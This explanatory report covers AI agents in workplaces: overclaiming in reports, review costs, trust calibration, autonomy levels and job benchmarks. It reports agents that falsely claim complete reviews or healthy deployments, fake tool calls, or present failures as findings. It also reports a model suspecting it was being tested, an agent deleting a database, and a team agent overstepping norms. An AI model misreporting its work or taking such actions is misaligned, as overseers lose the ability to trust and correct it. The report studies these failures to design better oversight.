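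In a separate set of 339 false or unsupported claims that agents admitted to after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. Others misreported a number or a test result, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave an unproven cause for a fault. Most of the agents had done real work. One merged the code, passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy service was still running the old version.

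After a user challenged the agent, fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time. That time excludes what the user spent reading, testing and typing, so the full burden on the user was greater.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents say so when they haven't read every file they were asked to review. They gave agents sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one distinctive line of it. Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files.

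The files contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but anyone reading their reports knew that someone still had to check the rest.

These rates come from five demanding scenarios that the researchers had refined until they reliably produced the behaviour. The rates therefore overstate how often it occurs in everyday work, but they are still useful for comparing models. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and more capable models in the same family were no more honest. Agents required to delegate parts of the review to other agents opened more files but disclosed the remaining gaps no more often.

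Training may encourage false claims of success. Claiming to have finished a tedious task takes far less work than finishing it, so a model can learn to do that instead if its grader can't tell the difference. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI traced false claims by its 2025 model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

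An agent's admission of failure is more believable than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared final reports with records of the work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program whose final version it had never run. The sample is small, but it suggests a reviewer with limited time should start with reports that claim full success.

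### What OpenAI's figures count

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and reported that it scored 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark probably counts something narrower than false statements of fact, the usual meaning of "hallucination", because OpenAI also described Astra as three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which matches the ratio between the two scores. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document OpenAI released with the model, describes several related tests.

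| Test | What it counts | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination benchmark | Probably misleading claims about what the model can do | 4.2% against 12.2% |
| Conversations that users had flagged | Factual errors | Substantially fewer |
| Coding deception | Final responses that misreport actions, access to tools, checks or work still under way | A quarter of Sol's rate |
| Broken search tool | Final messages that don't mention that search was unavailable | A tenth of Sol's rate |
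| Simulated internal coding tasks | Minor misbehaviour of any kind, including overstated success | 13.6% of tasks against 19.5% |

None of these figures measures how often ordinary work reports are false. OpenAI chose the deception tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the instructions that normally discourage it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI replaced the published hallucination figures with 2% and 9.4% on launch day and later restored the originals. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card didn't give the number of test items.

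The improvement over Sol is probably real, since it appears in every test. But Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, found that about half of the model's samples at the highest effort included suspicion of being tested, and it considers the model's good behaviour in its tests weak evidence. Reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had tried to deceive researchers suggest that honesty can also get worse between versions.

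### What reviewing takes

Code can pass automatic tests and still not satisfy a reviewer. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source software reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by AI models and 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR measured the AI patches against that rate. On this scale, the share of AI patches that maintainers would accept was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed.

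The only fault in some of these patches was poor style, while others broke different parts of the software or didn't fix the problem. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do much better. The gap matters mainly because it shows that the tests missed many of the things a reviewer looks for.

METR has also timed whole tasks, including the time spent checking and repairing the AI's work. Experienced open-source developers proposed tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer). In February, METR (2026) updated this result with a second trial. Developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

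Both intervals are consistent with no change, and the second trial probably understates the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of developers had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR believes AI speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but considers the trial very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. Estimates based on output tend to overstate the benefit. Epoch AI points out that engineers without AI would build less, or build different things, so the time they would need to reproduce everything an agent wrote is an upper limit on the time saved.

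Most of the 2026 data on review effort covers rounds, comments and waiting times, which are only a rough guide to the hours people spend. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% wanted more evidence before approving an AI's change than a person's. Respondents also reported that they more often rewrote part of the code themselves to verify it when an AI had written it, which is a time-consuming way to check.

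People's behavior differs from what they say they want. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 changes that agents had proposed to popular projects, and when there was a review, other agents had often done all of it. Some maintainers may have looked at the changes without leaving a comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' changes without a review fell from more than half to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for human changes. But projects still accepted agents' changes faster than people's, so some of the new reviews may be brief.

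### When reviewers tire

Suppose an agent reports 200 tasks as complete, but ten of them (5%) are not. If a reviewer catches 80% of these false reports, eight tasks go back for repair and two go unnoticed.

The 80% holds only if the reviewer is as careful with the last report as with the first. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and they wrote 22% fewer comments per review. The code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality. But over the same months, the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut back most on comments.

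If the catch rate falls by the same 22%, to about 62%, nearly four false reports get through. The fall could be steeper, since refusals of dangerous commands fell by about 70% over a session in Anthropic's study of permission prompts. The table applies both declines to the 200 tasks and assumes 20 minutes per check, or 67 hours in total.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False reports that pass | Review time per false report caught |
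|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80% | 2.0 | 8 hours |
| Catch rate falls as comments did | 62% | 3.8 | 11 hours |
| Catch rate falls as refusals did | 24% | 7.6 | 28 hours |

In the earlier example, catching an error in the board report saved about 13.5 hours (15 hours of consequences, less 90 minutes of repair). Review is therefore worth the time when the reviewer is alert, but not when the most tired reviewer does it. In practice, a tired reviewer would probably also spend less than 20 minutes on each report, which would shorten the review without catching any more errors.

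### Four ways to make checking cheaper

The good churn report attached evidence to each claim. This works well when a reader can settle the matter by glancing at a source the agent didn't produce. But genuine evidence can support a different claim from the one it's attached to, as when the service was healthy but running old code. The link should therefore identify the exact version and date. The harness should create the link from its own records, because agents have forged such records. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

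A second model can compare the report with those records before a person sees it. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report and the record of the work behind it. The model caught 60% of the unfaithful claims when asked only whether there were any. When they also gave it their list of common faults, it caught 87%, with roughly one false alarm for every ten reports. If the model caught 87% of the ten false reports in each batch of 200, and an alert person caught 80% of the rest, about one false report would get through in every four batches.

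That result depends on the two checks missing different errors, and they may well miss the same ones. A false claim that the model misses is probably harder than average for a person to catch too, and people may check less carefully if they know a model has already checked. Models also tend to rate their own output more highly, so the second model should ideally come from a different family. A report can also match the records when the work itself is wrong. If the agent wrongly counted paused subscriptions as lost and reported doing so, the second model would find no mismatch between the report and the records.

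Sampling saves the most time because a person reads only some of the work. But if the manager picks 20 of the 200 tasks at random, there is a 34% chance that the sample contains none of the ten false reports, and on average it contains just one. Sampling can therefore estimate how often an agent's reports are false, but it does little to catch individual false reports. Choosing some of the sample by risk helps. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that simple measures of a change's complexity could predict which changes would need a lot of review. But work that takes a long time to review isn't always the work with errors, so part of the sample should stay random.

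Tests agreed in advance take almost no time to run, and the agent can't redefine success afterwards. The manager could require the churn totals to match billing's dashboard and the slides to contain no customer names. Tests check only what somebody thought to include, which is why maintainers would have rejected half of the patches that passed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests written for one solution can also be too strict and reject others that are equally good. This seems to be the smaller problem, at least for the patches METR studied. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 software issues and found a valid patch for only one of them.

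These methods work best combined. Tests can check anything a program can verify, and a second model can look for claims the records don't support. The manager can then concentrate on what remains, such as whether the assumption about paused subscriptions is right. The manager can also fully redo a small random sample to find out what the other checks miss. Nearly all of this evidence comes from software, where tests and detailed logs already exist. For an office report, someone has to set them up first, which makes sense for a quarterly report but much less for a one-off memo.

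### Checking in a tenth of the time

Checking work should take a person much less time than doing it. A reasonable target is a tenth of the time, or 12 minutes for the two-hour churn report. With the earlier figures, the manager would then spend 54 minutes on the whole delegation, including repairs. If a good report cuts each check to 5 minutes, the 200 checks take 17 hours instead of 67, and an alert reviewer spends about 2 hours for each false report caught.

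People can check work faster by checking it badly, so a product has to meet a target for the share of errors caught as well as the time target. Testers can plant errors in some finished reports, such as last year's figures, a customer's name in a chart or a claim about a check that never ran, and mix those reports with sound ones. They should then time reviewers who know the job and count the errors the reviewers find. The test should include enough reports for the reviewers to get bored, because the catch rate on the fiftieth report is closer to what a company will get than the rate on the first. If reviewers miss more errors as the test goes on, the product should show each of them fewer reports, or rotate the work between them as Yu and colleagues suggest.

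The agent's reports need a separate test that includes some tasks it can't finish and some tools that don't work. The agent passes if it reports every gap. When it has no evidence for a claim that matters, it should write "not checked" next to the claim, so the manager knows where to spend the 12 minutes.

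## Moving from approving every step to supervising results

A manager who has checked twenty of an agent's churn reports and found one bad one has to decide how closely to check the twenty-first. Calibrated trust means relying on an agent as much as its record on that kind of work justifies. Over-reliance is relying on it more than that, and under-reliance is relying on it less.

These ideas come from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted an automated navigation system too much. When it malfunctioned, nobody stepped in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators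 made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named these two failures misuse and disuse.

A manager can also trust an agent about the right amount overall, but too much on some tasks and too little on others. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how closely a person's trust follows differences in what a system can do. A manager who spends ten minutes checking each part of an agent's work, whatever it is, has poor resolution. On the churn report, ten minutes is probably too long for totals that always match the billing dashboard and too short for the explanation of why churn rose.

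### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have long described automation in levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The levels of driving automation are a later example. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels based on what the user does.

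| Level | User's role | In the churn report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager plans and does the work, and asks the agent for a formula or a summary |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide up the plan, and the manager can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the manager about format and emphasis |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential step |
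| 5 | Observer | The agent finishes and sends the report, and the manager can only read a log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can work at level 2 if its developer makes it consult the user often, and a weak one can work at level 5 on a simple, contained task. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), the "allowed autonomy level" depends on how much accountability an organisation is willing to take on for what the agent does. According to the paper, most real applications will probably stay within the lowest three of its five levels.

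One level for a whole agent is too coarse, though. The manager might reasonably let the agent tidy a draft at level 4 but want level 2 for commentary the board will read. Permissions should therefore depend on the kind of task. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that works this way. Its agents can read data and edit files in the user's workflow folders without approval, but need approval to write anywhere else or to submit a job. Its developers want evidence that an agent can reliably resubmit repaired jobs without human correction before they let it do so unattended.

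### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent updates a shared project tracker, and anyone can restore an earlier version if an update is wrong. The manager approves and then checks 60 updates, and all of them are right. The true failure rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with this record, the manager can solve

(1 − ε)ᴺ = 0.05,

where ε is the failure rate and N is the number of updates. This is the same 5% test that set the runs of successes for the churn report. With N = 60, ε is 4.9%, so the manager can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. A quick approximation, known as the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of successes, which gives 5%.

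*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses the same formula to set the number of clean trials an agent needs before it can act without review. After ten clean approvals, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%.

Whether 5% is good enough again depends on how much harm a failure does. If restoring the tracker takes 10 minutes, a 5% failure rate adds an average of about 30 seconds of repair time per update. If approving an update takes a minute, the manager saves time by no longer approving them, even at the worst failure rate consistent with the record. Over 1,000 updates, that rate would mean roughly 50 failures and 8 hours of repairs, compared with 17 hours of approvals.

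The same 60 updates don't justify letting the agent email customers, because that is a different task and a sent email can't be undone. If a bad email took 10 hours to put right, a 5% failure rate would mean an average of half an hour of repair work per email sent.

The formula assumes that future updates will resemble past ones and that someone would have noticed any failure. The second assumption is often wrong when the record consists of approvals. If the manager noticed failures only as often as the testers in Anthropic's study refused dangerous commands (13.6%), 60 approvals with no noticed failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 36%. The record should therefore count results that somebody checked afterwards.

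*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that such trials measure how often an agent fails under review, but the manager needs to know how often it will fail without review. People may give an agent easier work while watching it, or correct it without recording a failure. After the manager stops approving updates, it would be sensible to keep checking a random sample of them.

The guarantee also applies to one kind of task at a time. If a company stops approving every step for ten kinds of task, each after 59 clean trials, there is up to a 40% chance that the agent fails at one or more of them over 5% of the time. To lower that chance to 5%, the company would need about 104 clean trials of each.

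A single failure shouldn't cancel the agent's whole record, but it raises the number of trials needed to support the same 5% limit from 59 to 93. A change to the agent is more serious. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate, and a certificate lapses if the agent's model, tools or working environment changes. Rerunning past tasks after each change would give the new version a record to start from.

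### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people supervise the company's agents. It draws on Claude Code sessions and 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.)

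Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This fits both trends, but so do other explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people finding the setting. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more input. Heavy users may also have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

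The reasons for stopping help explain what supervision involves. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns into groups, and these were the most common.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
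| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About one in seven interruptions happened because the person already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves, which isn't a sign of failure. The largest group involved context that Claude lacked or had got wrong, and an agent with a better memory of the workplace might need fewer of these corrections.

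On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may still have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessary questions.

In the customers' agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Only 0.8% of all the calls seemed irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls in the sample.

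### Whether agents could have more latitude

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits and the product mattered as well as the model. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

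This shows that people were giving agents more autonomy, but not that they had been wrong to give them less before. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds. Anthropic also cites METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledges that it isn't comparable with how long Claude ran. People could probably give agents more autonomy than they do now on work that is easy to check and undo, such as code with good tests. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

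Later figures show people going further. Anthropic reported in August that, by June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off completely. About 48% of active users of the command-line version had standing rules that allowed almost any command. Some of these people were surely experts working in a sandbox, but others may have been tired of the prompts.

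Now that auto mode is the default, the February measure is harder to use, because a new user who approves nothing by hand may trust the agent or may never have looked at the settings.

A supervisor can stop an agent that is spending an hour on the wrong analysis, but even with experience can't reliably stop a single fast command. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. Irreversible actions therefore still need confirmation beforehand.

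### An agent in the team chat

Claude Code mostly works for one person. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that worked for whole teams at a large technology company. The agent, called "Team Agent", had its own account and took part in chats, shared documents and bug trackers. It could schedule meetings, report bugs and comment on documents without being asked. More than 20 teams used it over five months, and the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of those teams.

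Some found it very useful, and one called it a "lifesaver." It retrieved a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and found a bug by a route that one participant thought no person would have tried. But it also broke rules that nobody had written down:

- It treated old notes as current, and left so many comments about differences between versions that several developers lost part of a morning to them.
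- It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs.
- It posted a link to a colleague's unfinished poster, which was in the team folder but not ready to share.
- It offered to set up meetings for people who were having a perfectly good discussion in the chat.
- It replied to requests for help, so colleagues assumed someone was dealing with them and stayed silent.

The agent had permission to do all of these things. Having access to a folder doesn't show whether its owner wants others to see its contents, and people find this hard to judge too. The developers had kept private conversations out of the agent's group memory, but some users then complained that the agent couldn't act on what they had told it in confidence.

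It was also unclear who the agent answered to. One participant compared it to an intern taking instructions from nine people. Some disliked an agent telling them what to do, while others wanted it to push back as a good project manager would. When an engineering lead told it to "stop talking" in a team channel, it sent the lead a private message asking to get such feedback privately, which impressed the lead. On another team, a participant was "freaked" out when the agent criticised the tone of a colleague's sarcastic joke.

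Participants thought an agent should begin with small tasks and gain independence by doing them well, like a new employee. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one said. Some teams limited the agent to low-stakes work at first, but found its abilities hard to predict. It could be excellent at debugging and still get the social norms wrong, a combination they rarely saw in people. This is a good reason to keep a separate record of the agent's performance on each kind of task, including speaking up unasked.

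Several people also felt watched, and some moved conversations about hiring to channels the agent couldn't see. Those who felt management had imposed the agent on them were less tolerant of its mistakes than those who had chosen to experiment with it.

The study can't show how common these reactions are. It relies on what 17 people at one company remembered, 11 of them software engineers, and nobody measured whether chats became quieter. Team Agent was also designed to be unusually forward and friendly. An agent that spoke only when someone tagged it would probably have caused far fewer of these problems, though it might not have found the bug.

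### The case against calling it a colleague

People were arguing about this long before agents existed. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute to the early 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a partner in decisions and Douglas Engelbart saw it as a way to extend human intellect under human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman sides with Engelbart, and *Tools and teams as interaction metaphors* (2022) records his advice to build tools rather than human-AI teams. In his view, a system can be highly automated and still leave people firmly in control, so they can benefit from it without treating it as a partner.

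The strongest part of this argument concerns responsibility. *Human-First AI* points out that an AI system, unlike a colleague, doesn't share responsibility for decisions and their results. A company can't discipline a model or sue it. If people start to think of an agent as the one who made the mistake, the people who could be held accountable may not feel responsible.

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the label has this effect. They surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 23% of whom worked at organisations that listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. In the experiment, managers had 20 minutes to find errors in five documents. Everyone in the same field got the same documents, but some managers read that they themselves had used an AI tool to write them, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written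 them, and some that a human employee called Alex had.

The label made no detectable difference across all 813 managers in the analysis, but it did have an effect among those whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts.

| Managers at organisations with AI agents on their charts | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for a further review | 50% | 72% |
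| Share of responsibility they took themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share they gave to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

(The last column adds the estimated effect of the label to the figure for the tool.) Accuracy fell by about 16%. Managers also asked for more help, which Wiles interpreted as passing the job on. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," she told Human Resources Director in July. But some of those requests may have been sensible, because the managers' reviews were worse and the experiment paid them for asking for help when they had missed most of the errors.

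This evidence is useful but less general than some summaries suggest. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors, but doesn't mention that the effect appeared only in this subgroup. If the subgroup was as common in the experiment as in the survey, it had about 190 people, just over 60 for each label. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to organisations, so the subgroup may differ in other ways. However, AI use, industry and company size didn't explain the result.

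The descriptions differed in tenure as well as label. Managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and it is reasonable to check an established team member less. But Alex, the human, had also been there for six months, and managers didn't check Alex's work less accurately. They seem to have treated the AI employee differently from both a tool and a person.

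### Why a tool is too simple a model

People who defend the colleague model reply that a tool does only what its user makes it do, whereas an agent that works alone for an hour needs instructions on which files are off limits, when to ask a question and when to stop. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind write that someone who delegates such work transfers some authority, assigns responsibility, sets boundaries and needs a way to establish trust. How much oversight a task needs depends partly on how easily someone can check the result and undo it.

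They also borrow two ideas from research on organisations. "Span of control" is the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. An "authority gradient" is a gap in status or experience that makes it hard for the junior person to speak up. Similarly, an agent that tends to agree with its user may carry out a request it should have questioned.

Qadri and colleagues reject the word "tool" for Team Agent because the agent assigned people work and intervened in their conversations. They also reject "teammate" because it suggests that the agent cares about its reputation and can feel shame, which teams normally rely on to hold each other to account. They suggest relying on predictable behaviour and clear chains of responsibility instead.

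Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, would still call an agent a teammate, but would add standards, rules for escalation and a human owner. They note that the same agent might need to be supervised as closely as an intern on unfamiliar work, but much less on a routine process. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) similarly advises introducing AI like a new hire, starting with less critical tasks.

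In practice, the two sides disagree less than their wording suggests. The colleague model is a good guide to handing over work, because a new employee also gets a limited job, some background and more freedom as their record grows. The tool model is right about who is responsible when the work goes wrong. A company can follow both without giving the agent a human name or a place on the organisational chart. Some of Team Agent's users trusted it more because of its personality, but a friendly manner is no evidence that the work is correct, so trust based on it is unlikely to match the agent's reliability.

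### What to require of supervision

The person supervising an agent should be able to see what it is doing without reading a full log. For the churn report, one screen could show the plan, the current step, anything the agent has changed or sent, and what it may do without asking. It should also show the agent's record on this kind of task and any standing instructions. One of Team Agent's users told it to respond less often, and it agreed, but the user didn't know where it had stored the instruction.

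Interrupting the agent should be just as simple. A stop should take effect before the agent's next action and leave the work at a saved checkpoint. The manager should be able to redirect the agent with a message, without restarting the task. In a team, anyone should be able to pause the agent, but only the person responsible should be able to restart it or widen its permissions. These requirements rule out level 5 for any work that affects people outside the team, because at that level the user is an observer who can only switch the agent off.

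Each agent also needs a named person who answers for its work. "Every agent is owned by a person," Wiles told Human Resources Director. That person's name should appear on everything the agent delivers, so the churn report would carry the manager's name, not the agent's. If the owner leaves, the agent should lose its permissions until someone else accepts the role.

The owner needs enough time to supervise the agents' work. An owner who has two hours a day for supervision and spends 12 minutes checking each piece of work can take responsibility for about ten pieces a day. If the agents produce 50, the company needs more owners, faster checks, or agents with a record good enough to justify checking only a sample.

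To test this, a company can plant a mistake partway through a long task, such as a switch to last year's data, while the owner is busy with other work. Testers should measure how long the owner takes to notice and how much the agent does after the order to stop. They should also ask everyone who receives the agent's work who is responsible for it. They should all give the same name, and the person they name should agree.

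## How agents perform in whole jobs

The person responsible for an agent's work usually wants it to take over part of a job. Most tests of agents instead give them a single task with a complete request and a clear end. A high score on such a test is a good sign, but a job has difficulties that the test leaves out.

Suppose that, the day before the board meets, the sales director asks the analyst who prepares the churn report for the names of the customers who left. At eleven a large customer threatens to cancel, and the manager wants that customer's usage figures before anything else. The company handbook requires finance to approve any revenue figure that goes to the board. The billing dashboard hasn't updated since Monday, and nobody has asked the analyst to find out why. None of this is technically hard, but the analyst has to notice the dashboard and decide what can wait, whose approval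 to get and what to tell the sales director.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical difficulty, which remains once someone has supplied the goal, the inputs and the authority to act, from organisational difficulty, which comes from the people and activities around the task. Fewer than a quarter of 522 prominent benchmarks claim to cover any organisational difficulty. Hua and Lian point out that two well-known benchmarks set in simulated companies also reset the company for each task, so one task never interferes with another.

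Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* reports that in a test of three agent systems, the completion rate fell from 16.7% to 8.7% as the number of tasks under way rose from 12 to 46. Details of one task interfered with another, and the agents had to keep checking whether the work they depended on was finished.

A high average score on the parts of assignments can also hide how few assignments an agent completes. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) placed coding agents in simulated engineering organisations with 26 colleagues, who between them knew what the software had to do. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests for the new features but completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. When two models, Seed Evolving and GPT-6 Astra, received all the requirements at the start, their test pass rates rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments.

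### Finished pieces of work

A finished product, such as a report or a drawing, is the easiest part of a job to test. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts design tasks that represent their occupations, and graders compare a model's work with a professional's. Barres and colleagues cite GDPval as evidence that models now approach or beat professionals on technical tasks.

Choosing representative tasks is hard. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of recreation workers. A camp director might think the job is mainly managing activities and equipment, while someone at a city community centre spends far more time on scheduling and paperwork. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are uneven. Their test has 206 tasks in eleven fields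 where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

Freelance projects set a tougher standard, because a paying client has to accept the result. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 such projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They include architecture, video, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that less than a year later Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8%. (The Decoder gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.) Claude Opus 4.8 reached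 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Anthropic has since released stronger models than Fable 5, so the current figure is probably higher.

Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its work until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. Many of the results still looked better than they were. Fable 5 designed a ring that was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was malformed and had no surface detail, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. A client who checked only the picture might have accepted the work.

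Agents were no worse at projects that had taken the freelancers longer, so time horizons don't apply here, though they work fairly well for software. The models still couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they took only minutes to make digital art that takes a person hours.

### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested agents on its own staff's work. For the first trial, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho chose three tasks from past work at Epoch. The agents failed all three, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

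By October, Epoch had 11 tasks and six models to test on them. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new research. Each model received about as much context as a new hire would, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the work by hand against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task.

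Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with scores of about 65%, but that doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models met the easier items on the list, since they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models being tested. Fable 5.1 produced an overcrowded chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

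*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including two that had just come out. None met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so a contractor's level on that task must be somewhat lower than the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks.

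On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This makes the other failures harder to fix, because an agent that rates its first draft as the best is less likely to revise it.

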